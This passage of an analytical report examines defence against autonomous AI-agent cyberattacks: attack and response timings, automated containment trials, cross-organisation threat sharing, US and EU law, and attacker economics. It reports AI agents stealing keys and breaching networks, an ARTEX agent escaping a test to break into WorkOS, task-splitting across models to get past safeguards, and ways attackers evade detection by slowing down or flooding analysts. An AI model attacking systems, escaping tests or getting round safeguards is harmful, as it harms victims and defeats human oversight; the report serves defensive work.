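| Reached a second machine, fastest case in 2025 | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| Changed tactics after a block, in an agent attack on Argentine health organisations in 2026 | 29 seconds | *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* |
| Began stealing data after entry, in one intrusion | Within 4 minutes | SecurityBrief US |
| Completed an attack on an Amazon decoy, with an AI agent doing all the work | 12 minutes 42 seconds | *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* |
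| Reached a second machine, average for criminals in 2025 | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Went from entry to theft, in Palo Alto Networks' fastest cases | 72 minutes | *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* |

Two of these figures are the fastest cases a firm has seen and three come from single incidents, so a typical attack may take longer. The 2025 average also includes criminals who worked by hand. Even so, CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 rule now looks too slow. Under the rule, a team should detect an intruder within one minute, investigate within ten and remove it within 60. A team that took the full hour would take twice as long as the average criminal takes to reach a second machine.

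The first alert has also become more urgent. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and pass the access to another group, which carries out the theft or extortion. The median time before the second group took over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, so an analyst who rates the break-in as minor typically no longer has hours to reconsider.

In Microsoft's case, the agent found a key and stole data within five minutes. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* points out that a security team could meet a five-minute target for answering alerts and still lose the data, though it stresses that this was a single case. The article favours systems that refuse improper requests before anyone investigates, as part of a wider argument for reducing what attackers can reach.

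### How long people take to decide

The best recent example of a slow response comes from the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a non-profit of security experts, mostly volunteers, who look for software flaws and warn the owners. On 21 September 2026, an attacker broke in through two previously unknown flaws in DIVD's helpdesk software. An AI agent took complete control of the server within seconds, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026).

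The agent was easy to notice. DIVD called the attack "loud and very very messy" and said the agent had spoiled its own attempt to intercept traffic by trying passwords at the same time. The agent also left long comments in its code, which helped the investigators.

DIVD noticed the intrusion after 19 minutes. It then took 19 hours to prepare a first response and another nine hours to contain the attack, according to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*. DIVD's response team, DIVD CSIRT, lists the case as starting on 22 September, which fits this account. Barriers between parts of the network and the team's work kept the agent from going deeper, but it had already read and copied some data.

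At the pace CrowdStrike estimates, an agent would issue about 475 commands in 19 minutes and 28,500 in the next 19 hours. If DIVD had noticed the intruder instantly, it would have saved only 19 minutes out of more than 28 hours. Spending on faster detection would have helped DIVD far less than having somebody on duty who could disconnect the server.

DIVD may be unusually slow because it depends on volunteers. But OpenAI, with far more money and staff, took five and a half hours after its July alert to begin stopping its tests. Florian Roth's estimate of an hour to take a production system offline looks optimistic compared with either case.

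Much of this time is spent finding someone with the authority to decide. Disconnecting the pump company's supplier portal stops orders, so an analyst at 2 a.m. may want a manager's approval, and the manager may want to know how certain the analyst is. *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an adviser's recommendation that organisations decide in advance who may isolate systems. This costs almost nothing and could remove a good part of the delay.

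Because of the delay, defenders may also get less protection than Lohn's mathematics suggests. In his main example, an attacker needs about 300 attempts to get through 15 barriers. If each attempt took one command, a person issuing 30 commands an hour would need ten hours, while an agent issuing 1,500 would need 12 minutes. A company that takes an hour to decide could notice the agent's first attempt and still lose its customer records. Real attempts often take several commands, and some involve waiting, but the agent would have to be five times slower for the company to stop it in time.

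### Automatic containment

Software can close this gap by disconnecting machines without waiting for a person. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested AI defenders that could do this in a simulated company. The attack imitated a well-known ransomware group. It scanned the network, then took over more machines and stole files.

When a sensor raised an alarm, a defending agent could search the activity logs a limited number of times. One kind of agent looked for connections to an attacker's outside control server, and another looked for stolen data leaving the network. The agent then had to submit a report in a fixed format that named a target and requested an action from an approved list. Ordinary software checked the report and carried out the block. If the report was missing or malformed, the software did nothing.

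| Outcome in 18 trials | Trials | Machines infected | Files stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid report, attacker blocked | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Report rejected because of its format | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Valid report that did not confirm an attack | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The successful blocks came 26 to 76 seconds after the defending agent received its first prompt. That is faster than any human team could investigate, but it excludes the time the sensor took to raise the alarm. Every block targeted the attacker's address and port. In one trial, ordinary monitoring traffic went to the same outside machine as the attacker's traffic, and the defending agent blocked only the hostile connection.

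Four of the five failures came from the format check, which exists to keep a model's mistakes from breaking the network. In three, GPT-4o-mini wrote its analysis in prose and never produced the required report. In the fourth, Claude 3.5 Haiku submitted eight reports but didn't include one in its final answer, and the software ignored the earlier ones in case the model had revised its conclusions. Newer models may mostly avoid this problem, since GPT-5.2 contained the attack in all six of its trials. But a strict check will always let some attacks through when the defending model makes a clerical mistake.

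The trials can't show how often PocketAgents would block innocent activity, because every trial contained an attack. Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge this and name tests with ordinary traffic as the next step. They also repeated one attack scenario with few variations and did not test hostile text in the logs. The result is good evidence that an AI defender can act within about a minute, but a company that wants to use one still needs to know how often it would cut off customers.

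### The cost of a wrong shutdown

False alarms become more expensive when software acts on them. In the grouping example, the pump company wrongly suspected about seven accounts every ten days, or about 250 a year. Suppose the software responds each time by taking the supplier portal offline for an hour, which costs $2,000 in lost orders and staff time. The false alarms then cost $500,000 a year. If the software instead suspends only the suspicious account for 15 minutes, and each suspension costs $20, the annual cost falls to $5,000. For a company that expects one $500,000 theft a year, taking the portal offline would save almost nothing, while suspending accounts would save about $495,000, provided that the suspension stops the intruder.

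Companies can therefore automate small, reversible actions long before they automate large ones. Mohsin and colleagues propose a five-level scale from manual work to full autonomy. At the lower levels, the software recommends an action and a person approves it. At higher levels, it handles low-risk incidents alone and passes ambiguous or critical ones to an analyst. The decision to automate should also depend on how reliable the alert is. A well-placed decoy produces almost no false alarms, so a touch on it can justify an immediate block that an unusual login can't.

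Alerts are hardest to interpret and act on in factories. An odd reading from a machine at the pump company might mean an attack, a worn part or a normal change in production, and few sites employ people who understand both the network and the machinery. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that only 26% of practitioners who work with industrial systems rate their detection as highly effective. Blocking traffic in a factory can also interrupt a physical process, so a person should probably make the final decision, even though this gives the attacker more time.

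Attackers can also turn automatic containment against the company. If software locks any account after five failed logins, an agent that knows the names of all 300 staff can lock everyone out with 1,500 guesses. An agent could also make the portal look infected so that the software disconnects it. Limiting how much the software can shut down in an hour reduces this risk, but it also helps an intruder who has taken over more machines than the limit covers.

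### From containment to repair

A block closes one route, and an agent may already be looking for another. In the Argentine campaign, one AI agent chose the tasks and a second carried them out. They changed tactics 29 seconds after the first block, and 17 minutes later they had taken five scrambled passwords from a server that controls staff accounts. CrowdStrike found that the attackers had compromised at least 15 health organisations. Against such an attacker, a block gives the company some minutes, in which it has to close every route the agent has found.

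Repair is much slower than containment. The median time to completely fix a flaw that attackers were exploiting rose from 32 days to 43 in 2026, according to Verizon figures in *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*. If the pump company evicts an agent today but takes six weeks to patch the supplier portal, every campaign in between can exploit the same flaw.

AI may shorten this stage too. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents design changes to firewalls, routers and computers after an attack, then reran the attack on a copy of the network. Of 1,782 attempted fixes, 46.7% slowed or stopped the attack and kept the network connected. A single agent doing all the work succeeded in 10.7% of attempts. Most of the improvement came from having separate agents propose, apply and criticise each fix.

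A fix counted as a success if it reduced the attacker's progress at all, and the benefit levelled off at about half of the attack's steps after four fixes. The test for broken services checked only that one machine could reach another and that a web page loaded. A fix that passed could still stop the pump company's suppliers from placing orders. Frydman and colleagues used a scripted attacker that repeated the same steps each time. They leave it to people to decide whether to apply a fix to a real network.

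## What can organisations detect together that none can detect alone?

Suppose an AI agent tries two passwords at each of 500 organisations on the same day, including the pump company. Like the others, the company gets about ten unusual failed logins on an ordinary day, from forgetful suppliers and automated scanners, and the agent raises the total to about 12. If ordinary failures come at random, the company sees 12 or more on three days in ten even without the agent, so nobody investigates.

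Now suppose that all 500 organisations send records of their failed logins to one place. The usual total is 5,000 a day, and chance alone rarely moves it by more than about 150. The agent adds 1,000, so the increase is easy to detect.

However, the jump could come from hundreds of unrelated scanners that start looking for a newly published flaw on the same day. To find a single agent's campaign, the organisations also have to share details that link its attempts.

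### Matching attempts

The table lists the main details that organisations could share.

| Shared detail | What a match suggests | How easily an attacker can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The same server | Easily, by renting another |
| Account identifier | The same customer, or the same stolen account | Fairly easily, with a supply of stolen accounts |
| Agent identifier | The same registered agent | An attacker can't forge a signed one, but can leave it out |
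| Tools | The same framework or set of tools | With more difficulty, because few tools may suit the job |
| Timing and order of actions | The same software or instructions | Pauses are easy to add, but some steps have to come before others |

Mittelsteadt and colleagues rank such details by how hard they are for an attacker to change, using a scheme called the Pyramid of Pain. Addresses and file hashes are at the bottom, and methods are at the top.

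The clues at the top last longest, but they also tend to be the least distinctive, because many intruders use the same methods, so it helps to combine several. Suppose the agent's attempts have three features in common, and each feature also appears in one in 20 of the 5,000 ordinary failures. About 250 ordinary failures share any one feature with the agent, but fewer than one a day shares all three. Even if the agent changed each feature half the time, about 125 of its 1,000 attempts would still show all three, enough to stand out in the pool.

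This calculation assumes that the features are unrelated, which they often aren't. Two attackers who run the same copy of ARTEX will use the same tools in much the same order. More than 1,600 ARTEX systems were live on the internet in November, so a match may identify the software rather than the attacker. Knowing the software is enough to block the activity, but not to count campaigns or identify who is behind them.

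*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a small case in which a thief searched a group of decoys for credentials for AI services. The thief used six addresses in six days and gave between 43 and 473 false names on each visit, many of them borrowed from AI companies' web crawlers. hrbrmstr could still connect the visits because each began with the same kind of probe and went through the same list of files. The thief took 53 fake cloud credentials, and at least one was later used from a machine that had never contacted the decoys. A fake credential can therefore connect two machines that have no address in common.

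The thief was running a script. An agent might choose different files each time, but it would still have to try a stolen credential to learn whether the credential worked.

### Sector centres and national agencies

Companies already pool some information through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), most of which serve one industry. The ISAC for financial companies has members in more than 70 countries. The ISAC for electricity companies runs a programme called CRISP, in which each utility installs a device that sends records of its network activity to central analysts in near real time. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, CRISP covers about 70% of the North American electricity market.

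CRISP is the closest existing equivalent to the pool of failed logins, because it collects activity before anyone at the utility has judged it suspicious. A centre that relies on people to send in reports would never receive one about two wrong passwords.

An industry centre also collects reports only from its own industry. If the same agent targets the pump company, a hospital and a bank, they may report it to three different centres. Small organisations often don't take part, because sorting through shared data takes time and expertise. US state and local governments have their own centre, but SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that many of these governments have fewer than five security staff and that federal support for the centre has changed. The pilot it describes will test whether OpenAI's technology can help these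 governments find and rank their weaknesses, which is useful but doesn't pool evidence of attacks.

National agencies can combine reports from many industries. The FBI's November alert on ARTEX drew on attacks in finance, healthcare, energy and several other sectors. On 1 December the FBI's director promoted Countershift, a six-step approach partly meant to streamline reporting (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). But agencies depend on victims to notice and report incidents, and each agency mainly serves one country.

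US responsibilities are also somewhat unsettled. The White House set up an AI task force without CISA. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' concerns that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators because of CISA's absence.

### Decoy networks

A cloud company can watch for campaigns without waiting for others to report them. Amazon runs MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of decoys that imitate commonly attacked software and record nearly two billion malicious interactions a day, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*. A new decoy that imitates an AI system now typically receives its first attack within 107 minutes, down from 19.5 hours two years ago.

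MadPot's decoys are spread widely, so an attacker who tries many targets across the internet is likely to touch several of them, and Amazon can compare the visits. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that Amazon uses MadPot's findings to update its cloud customers' detection rules and firewalls within 30 minutes, and that the network helped uncover Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group.

In the autumn of 2026, Amazon's MadPot captured attackers' ARTEX agents' own records of their campaigns. Amazon had set up decoys that looked like services for reaching AI models, and the agents sent requests to them. The requests contained the records because an agent has to tell its model what it has done so far so that the model can choose the next step.

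Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the records listed hundreds of targets. In the largest campaign, the agents stole access keys from exposed AI applications, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool, which they used to pay for the AI processing behind further thefts. The operators had told the agents to work through countries in a fixed order and to grade each key by what it could access.

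No single victim could have learned any of this from its own logs. Amazon notified customers who might have been affected and published its findings so that other organisations could investigate. It warned that the agents had not necessarily broken into every target they listed.

This was partly luck, because the agents chose a fake service. Operators can learn to check where their agents send requests. The decoys captured the records between 3 October and 5 November, and Amazon published its report on 13 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. A target without an Amazon account may have had to wait up to six weeks after the first capture for that report.

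### AI developers

Attackers can also divide a task between AI providers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers asked AI models to write malicious code. The researchers succeeded 3% of the time with one model and 43% of the time when they split the work between Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, already lets its members share security information. But it admits only companies that build or deploy frontier models at scale, which leaves out cloud companies that might be hosting the attacker's servers. In May 2026 all its members were American. It also works on biological risks and general AI policy, so offensive agents get only part of its attention.

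Even if every provider joined, connecting the two halves of a task would be hard. The accounts may have different names and payment details, and neither set of prompts has to mention the other. Analysts would have to recognise that code produced by one model had appeared in a prompt to another. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe this as an open research problem.

### The law on sharing and reporting

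In the United States, the main law on voluntary sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they exchange signs of an attack with each other or the government. It also protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

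Congress originally set the law to expire after ten years. It has since let the law lapse twice, and the latest extension runs to 11 December 2026, as Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported in late November. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would renew the law through 2035 and require the government to remain able to share threat information in real time. A coalition of 35 business associations supports this, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate's version of the defence bill stalled in July after a 50–46 procedural vote. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate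 stalemate* (2026).

A 2022 US law will require infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The requirements take effect only when CISA publishes the final rules, and the government missed deadlines for doing so in October 2025 and May 2026. It then set a target of September 2026 but gave no update on whether it would meet that date, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. One security executive estimates that the rules would cover about 316,000 organisations.

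The European Union's NIS2 directive, as adopted in 2022, already requires organisations in important sectors to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

These reporting duties do little to help detect a campaign like the one in the opening example. Two failed logins are not a significant incident, so none of the 500 organisations would have to report them. Reporting laws help governments count successful attacks and warn others about them, but finding a quiet campaign depends on voluntary sharing, which has a weaker legal basis in the United States.

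### A common alert and an exchange

In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed two ways to improve information sharing. The first is a common format for security alerts about agents, mainly for AI providers and the companies that host agents. The researchers found existing alerts slow and inconsistent. Some name a product such as Gemini without giving the version, and few include details that another company could search for. Terms such as "80–90% automated" have no agreed meaning.

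An alert in the new format would include which model and version the attacker used, what software coordinated it, how the attacker got past the model's safeguards and how much of the work the agent did alone. It would cover the agent's methods and tools in detail, with less emphasis on addresses and file hashes. The provider would publish one version for people and another for security software. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want an industry group, perhaps the Agentic AI Foundation, to start work on the format quickly and an established standards body to take over later.

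Their second proposal is an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE), where providers would combine signals individually too weak to justify an alert. ACE is modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to fight online scams. That exchange has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of the signals it shares are new to the organisation receiving them.

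The table shows how the work could be divided. The pump company would not be a member, but could contribute through its industry's centre.

| Organisation | What it could contribute | What it could do after a match |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Patterns in account activity and in the use of tools | Close the account or cancel a stolen key |
| Cloud company | Records of suspicious servers and visits to decoys | Shut down the servers |
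| Sector centre or national agency | Reports from its industry or country | Warn likely targets |
| Target, such as the pump company | Failed logins and contacts with decoys | Block the activity and search older logs |

Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that AI and cloud companies install sensors where requests enter their systems, as utilities do under CRISP, or run a shared network of decoys. Agent identifiers would let analysts connect one agent's visits to different companies. For agents without identifiers, analysts would have to match visits by behaviour.

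Industry would run the exchange, preferably with government money so that it protects the public as well as its members. The United States is the obvious sponsor because so many AI and cloud companies are based there, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues also suggest a smaller country or a group of countries because US cybersecurity funding is uncertain. Membership fees could also fund the exchange, but they might exclude organisations that can't afford them.

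Companies and governments have started several related projects since May, but none is quite the ACE. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an alliance of more than 120 organisations led by Nvidia proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) in August. Under the draft, companies would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, and SAFE would analyse what went wrong and might publish detection rules. This would help organisations learn from accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, but carefully reviewing an incident afterwards is slower than comparing live activity.

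The US government has created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds in software. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and helps distribute patches. The pump company might learn from Gold Eagle that its portal software has a flaw, but not that an agent is exploiting that flaw at 499 other organisations.

### Liability, privacy and competition

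A company that reports an attack also creates evidence that its customers or a regulator could use against it. Legal protection for sharing could reduce this risk, and in November the White House task force discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that legal uncertainty has not stopped sharing so far. But a company will hesitate to install a permanent sensor if its own legal protection may lapse every few months.

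Privacy is a bigger problem for AI providers than for the pump company, because a prompt discloses much more than an address and the time of a failed login. The exchange could ask providers to share patterns, such as the order in which an account used its tools, rather than prompts. Some forms of encryption also let parties find matches in their data without showing it to each other. Simpler disguises, such as scrambling network addresses with a standard formula, may be weak. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older type, so anyone who knew the formula could scramble them all and look for matches.

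The minimum amount of data the exchange would need is unknown, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues want research on this before anyone builds it. Anyone who broke into a central store could also learn what defenders can detect.

AI and cloud companies compete, and a company can embarrass itself by reporting misuse. Some members of the exchange might use its warnings but contribute none. Antitrust law is also a worry when rivals share information, although the 2015 US law exempts the sharing of threat indicators while it remains in force. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all take part in the Global Signal Exchange, which is good evidence that rivals can cooperate. But online scammers exploit all of these companies from outside, whereas a company reporting an offensive agent may have to tell its rivals that its own model did the hacking.

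### False evidence

An attacker can also feed a sharing system bad information. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a case from Palo Alto Networks in which attackers put the web addresses of legitimate security companies into researchers' decoys. Other organisations used the results from the decoys and blocked those companies.

An exchange could require matching reports from several members before it recommends a block. This protects against one careless or dishonest member, but not against an agent that visits 500 organisations under a false name. hrbrmstr's thief claimed to be several AI companies' crawlers, and a pool that trusted those names would have collected many matching reports blaming the wrong companies. The exchange should therefore give more weight to evidence that an attacker can't easily forge, such as a signed agent identifier or a fake password that only one decoy had offered.

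People share some false information without meaning to deceive anyone. After the October patches for two flaws in PHP, people posted hundreds of AI-written attack programs that didn't work, and Help Net Security reports that the security community had to check each one. An exchange that accepted every submission would have the same problem with false alarms as a single company, but on a larger scale.

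### Alerts that arrive too late

Public warnings have been slow. The FBI issued its alert on ARTEX about three months after the attacks began, and Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002 about two months after detecting the group. A fast agent will finish with its first victims long before any exchange warns them.

A shared warning can still protect the organisations that the agent reaches later. Suppose the agent spreads its visits to the 500 organisations over 11 days, and each organisation notices 5% of hostile attempts, the rate in Lohn's example. If the exchange acts on the third matching report, it will need about 60 attempts on average. At two attempts per organisation, the agent will have visited 30 organisations by then, which takes roughly 16 hours. A warning sent 30 minutes later would reach about 469 organisations before the agent does. With a 72-hour delay, the number falls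 to about 334. A two-week delay would be too long to protect any organisation from the agent's first visit.

If the agent visits all 500 within a few minutes, even a fast warning comes after the first attempts. It can still prompt the organisations to check whether any of the passwords worked and to evict the agent if one did. But the warning has to reach a person or software able to act on it, even at a weekend.

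## How do adaptive attackers change the cost and value of detection?

Evicting an intruder doesn't stop its operator from trying again, at the same company or elsewhere. Most criminals will carry on as long as their attacks are profitable. Detection can therefore protect a company both by stopping a campaign and by making the next one unprofitable.

### When an attack pays

A campaign is worth running if:

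chance of success × prize > running cost + value of what detection would destroy

An attacker's running costs include the AI model, servers and wages. Detection can deprive the attacker of stolen accounts, rented servers and exploits. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a particular flaw, so it becomes much less useful once people fix that flaw.

Suppose ten barriers protect company records worth $1 million to a criminal. As in Lohn's main example, each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a barrier, and the defender notices 5% of failed attempts. If the number of attempts varies at random, the attacker has about a 51% chance of breaking each barrier before the defender notices. The chance of breaking all ten is 0.513^10, or about 0.13%, so the average campaign is worth about $1,260.

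A human team might cost $20,000 (four people at $2,500 a week for two weeks), while an agent might cost $100. The table assumes for now that detection destroys nothing of value.

| Defence | Chance of success | Expected gain | Human campaign at $20,000 | Agent campaign at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten barriers, 5% detection | 0.13% | $1,260 | Loses $18,740 | Earns $1,160 |
| Ten barriers, 10% detection | 0.002% | $24 | Loses $19,976 | Loses $76 |
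| Five of the ten barriers still broken, 5% detection | 3.5% | $35,500 | Earns $15,500 | Earns $35,400 |

The first defence deters the human team but not the agent. The company could deter the agent too by raising its detection rate to 8%, which is less than double its current rate. If the cost of an agent campaign fell to $1, the company would need a rate of about 16%.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention expected cost per success, which is the cost of a campaign divided by its chance of success. Against the first defence, this is about $79,500 for the agent and $15.9 million for the human team, so the $1 million prize is worth pursuing for the agent but not for the human team.

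A criminal who runs one $100 campaign will almost certainly lose the money, but spending $100,000 to attack 1,000 similar companies gives a 72% chance of robbing at least one. Attacking as many with human teams would cost $20 million.

Lohn's own formula, which ignores lucky attackers, would put the expected gain at $58 and suggest that even the agent campaign loses money.

### Measured costs and earnings

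The $20,000 for a human team is an assumption, but Check Point has measured what some agent attacks cost. It found ten ARTEX systems whose operators had left their databases exposed, so it could read the operators' instructions and see what the agents did next.

From 14 to 29 October 2026, two of these systems attacked ten services that unofficially distribute iPhone apps. Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) reports that the agents processed about 36 billion tokens and that Check Point put the cost of the AI models at $700 to $1,500. That is $70 to $150 per target, so the assumed $100 is about right. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that Check Point saw large-scale attacks run for a few hundred dollars.

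These figures leave out servers and the operator's time, though the operator mostly just asked how the work was going. The targets may also have been easier than a company with ten working barriers.

The operators used 36 billion tokens from Chinese models, at an average of two to four cents per million. Buying that many tokens through stolen access to AI models would have cost more, at least $3,600 at the prices Google found. Attackers can spend less by stealing the keys themselves, which brought the cost of the models close to zero in the largest campaign that Amazon's decoys recorded.

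Little of what the agents took was usable. Those that attacked the app services took more than 300 certificates for signing iPhone apps, but only three suited the operator's purpose. In another campaign, agents spent about five days on 13 sites that trade accounts for Chinese mobile games and collected more than 190,000 sets of login data. Check Point estimated that about 6,000 of these still worked.

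A third operator told agents to steal cryptocurrency. The agents pursued 292 objectives and produced 400,791 messages and 230 security findings, but earned nothing. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that they sometimes mistook a successful reply from a payment system for a successful theft.

A successful break-in may therefore earn nothing, so the $1 million prize in the example should be the amount a criminal can expect to make from the records. If only one theft in ten can be turned into money, the expected gain falls from $1,260 to $126, which barely covers the agent's costs. The difficulty of making money from stolen data helps deter attackers but does little for companies already robbed. The owners of the 300 certificates may have to replace all of them, even though the thief could use only three.

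### What detection destroys

As running costs approach zero, almost any chance of success is worth pursuing unless getting caught is expensive. If the $100 campaign relies on an exploit worth $50,000 and detection makes it worthless, the operator can expect to lose almost $49,000. Losing a stolen account worth $1,200 would be enough to eliminate the profit.

In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, Fabian (2026) expects attackers to differ greatly in how readily they accept mistakes by agents. Fabian, who leads the teams that test Google's defences by attacking them, argues that attackers with a specific target hesitate to rely on unpredictable agents, because a noisy mistake could expose expensive tools or access that took a long time to get. Ransomware gangs and criminals who sell access to networks can accept some mistakes because they care more about volume and speed.

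Fabian also expects attackers to lose less when they are detected. AI makes custom attack tools cheap to build and automates the search for flaws, so attackers may worry less about exposing the tools and flaws they have. Google figures reported by SlashGear fit this prediction. Attackers exploited more than 20 previously unknown flaws in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month a year earlier. But attackers could also be finding more flaws while being just as careful.

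Servers are easy to replace, and blocked agents often change address. But a server can hold evidence of several campaigns. The internet-scanning firm Censys found other attack tools on 155 of 1,465 machines with an exposed ARTEX console. CrowdStrike uncovered the attacks on South Korean financial institutions partly because the attackers had left their prompts and session histories in public folders, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*.

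Detection costs an operator most when it spoils many campaigns at once. Suppose an operator has 900 campaigns left to run, all using the same exploit, when one company notices it. If a shared warning makes the exploit useless everywhere, the operator loses about $1 million in expected profit. One company's sensors can rarely cause a loss that large, but a shared warning can if it arrives before most of the campaigns have run.

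### Learning what raises an alert

National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* describes CrowdStrike's finding that VAPOR PANDA, a China-linked group that targeted more than 200 organisations, had agents pursue several routes at once and switch when one failed. An agent that could also learn which actions lead to eviction would avoid them, lowering the detection rate *d*.

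Halving *d* from 5% to 2.5% raises the expected gain in the example from $1,260 to about $20,500. That reduction would also let the human team break even.

But these lessons are hard to learn. An attacker can't usually see the company's alerts, and mostly learns of them by losing access. If the company evicts the attacker three hours after an alert, any of hundreds of actions might have triggered it. The company can also change its detection rules and move its decoys, making the attacker's knowledge out of date.

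Quieter methods may also work less often. If they halve both the detection rate and the chance *p* that an attempt breaks a barrier, the expected gain falls slightly, to about $1,100. The attacker benefits only if the detection rate falls by a larger proportion than *p* does.

### Slowing down

An agent that waits between actions is harder to detect with rules that count activity over a short period. Waiting also lowers *d*, but the agent gives up the speed that makes agents dangerous. At one attempt a minute, Storm-0940's 151,000 failed sign-ins would have taken 105 days.

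A slow intruder also gives the company more time to find it by other means, such as an audit, and to patch the flaw or change the password that let it in. Suppose an agent halves *d* to 2.5% by making one attempt an hour, but the company finds intruders after a week on average even if it misses every attempt. A successful campaign takes about five days, and the average campaign is worth about $9,400. That is less than half of what the lower detection rate alone would give, but still seven times the gain from the original fast campaign.

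Waiting costs an operator less with an agent than with a human team. The team has to be paid while it waits, whereas an agent uses few tokens, and the operator can run hundreds of other campaigns in the meantime. Each attack takes longer, but the operator may lose very little overall.

Slowing down helps an agent only against a company that would otherwise respond quickly. Breaking ten barriers takes about 200 attempts on average. An agent could make that many in eight minutes at the pace CrowdStrike estimates, assuming one command per attempt. If the company takes an hour to respond, the agent's chance of success is close to 100%, however early the first alert comes.

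The FBI considers current ARTEX attacks noisy enough to trigger alerts but too fast for defenders to coordinate a response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. @IT reports that Google also distinguishes between noticing an attack and stopping it. Attackers have little reason to be quiet until companies respond faster, so attacks in late 2026 may be noisy partly because defenders are slow.

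### Flooding defenders with alerts

An attacker can also overwhelm the analysts who read the alerts while leaving the sensors working. Suppose the company's software flags 15% of failed attempts and analysts read a third of the alerts, which gives the 5% detection rate in the example. If the attacker triggers enough extra alerts that analysts can read only a sixth of them, *d* falls to 2.5% and the expected gain rises to $20,500. The extra alerts may also delay the response to those that analysts do read.

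The flood uses up the attacker's tokens, addresses and perhaps stolen accounts, and it reveals to the company that something is happening. A company that would never disconnect a server over one odd login might do so over 20,000. The flood also hides very little if the company's software groups the alerts into one case.

Attacks can also overwhelm defenders without anyone planning it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that security teams set priorities by separating a few sophisticated attacks from many simple ones, which becomes harder if agents make sophisticated attacks common. A Cloud Security Alliance briefing with more than 800 security chiefs, some from organisations that agents had already compromised, found that response teams built to handle one incident were facing attacks at several sites at once.

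### Sharing and returning

Agents working for one operator can share what they find, which reduces the number of barriers *n* that the next campaign faces. If one agent breaks three barriers before the company evicts it, the next can start at the fourth, unless the company has repaired the first three. An agent that returns after eviction has the same advantage, and each return also increases the number of campaigns *N*.

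If the company repairs everything each time it evicts the attackers, they need about 795 campaigns on average to reach the records, at a total cost of $79,500. If it repairs nothing, each campaign breaks about one barrier before the company notices, and the next campaign continues from there. The attackers then need only about 10 or 11 campaigns and spend roughly $1,000.

Most companies will fall between these extremes. Each barrier left broken nearly doubles the value of the next campaign. One missed password raises it from $1,260 to about $2,450, and five missed repairs raise it to about $35,000. Better detection can't easily make up for this. With five barriers still broken, doubling the detection rate lowers the value to about $4,900, which is still nearly four times the value after a full repair.

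Full repair means replacing every credential the attacker might have copied, as well as those the company saw it use. CrowdStrike recommends replacing signing keys and service credentials after any suspected exposure of data, including keys in old backups and exported staff directories. A two-year-old backup may contain a password that still works.

A security researcher's ARTEX agent escaped from a test and broke into one of the sales applications of WorkOS, a company that makes tools for software developers. WorkOS admitted that it had been slow to notice. It then changed the credentials of connected services, blocked internet access to all its internally developed tools and started using ARTEX to look for other weaknesses. Changing the credentials restores a barrier, and blocking internet access removes routes that a returning agent might have tried.

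Repair can't erase everything an attacker has learned. An operator may still have a map of the network and a good idea of which actions raised alerts, and this knowledge would make the next campaign more efficient. The defender also learns from each eviction and can add a barrier or a decoy before the attacker comes back.

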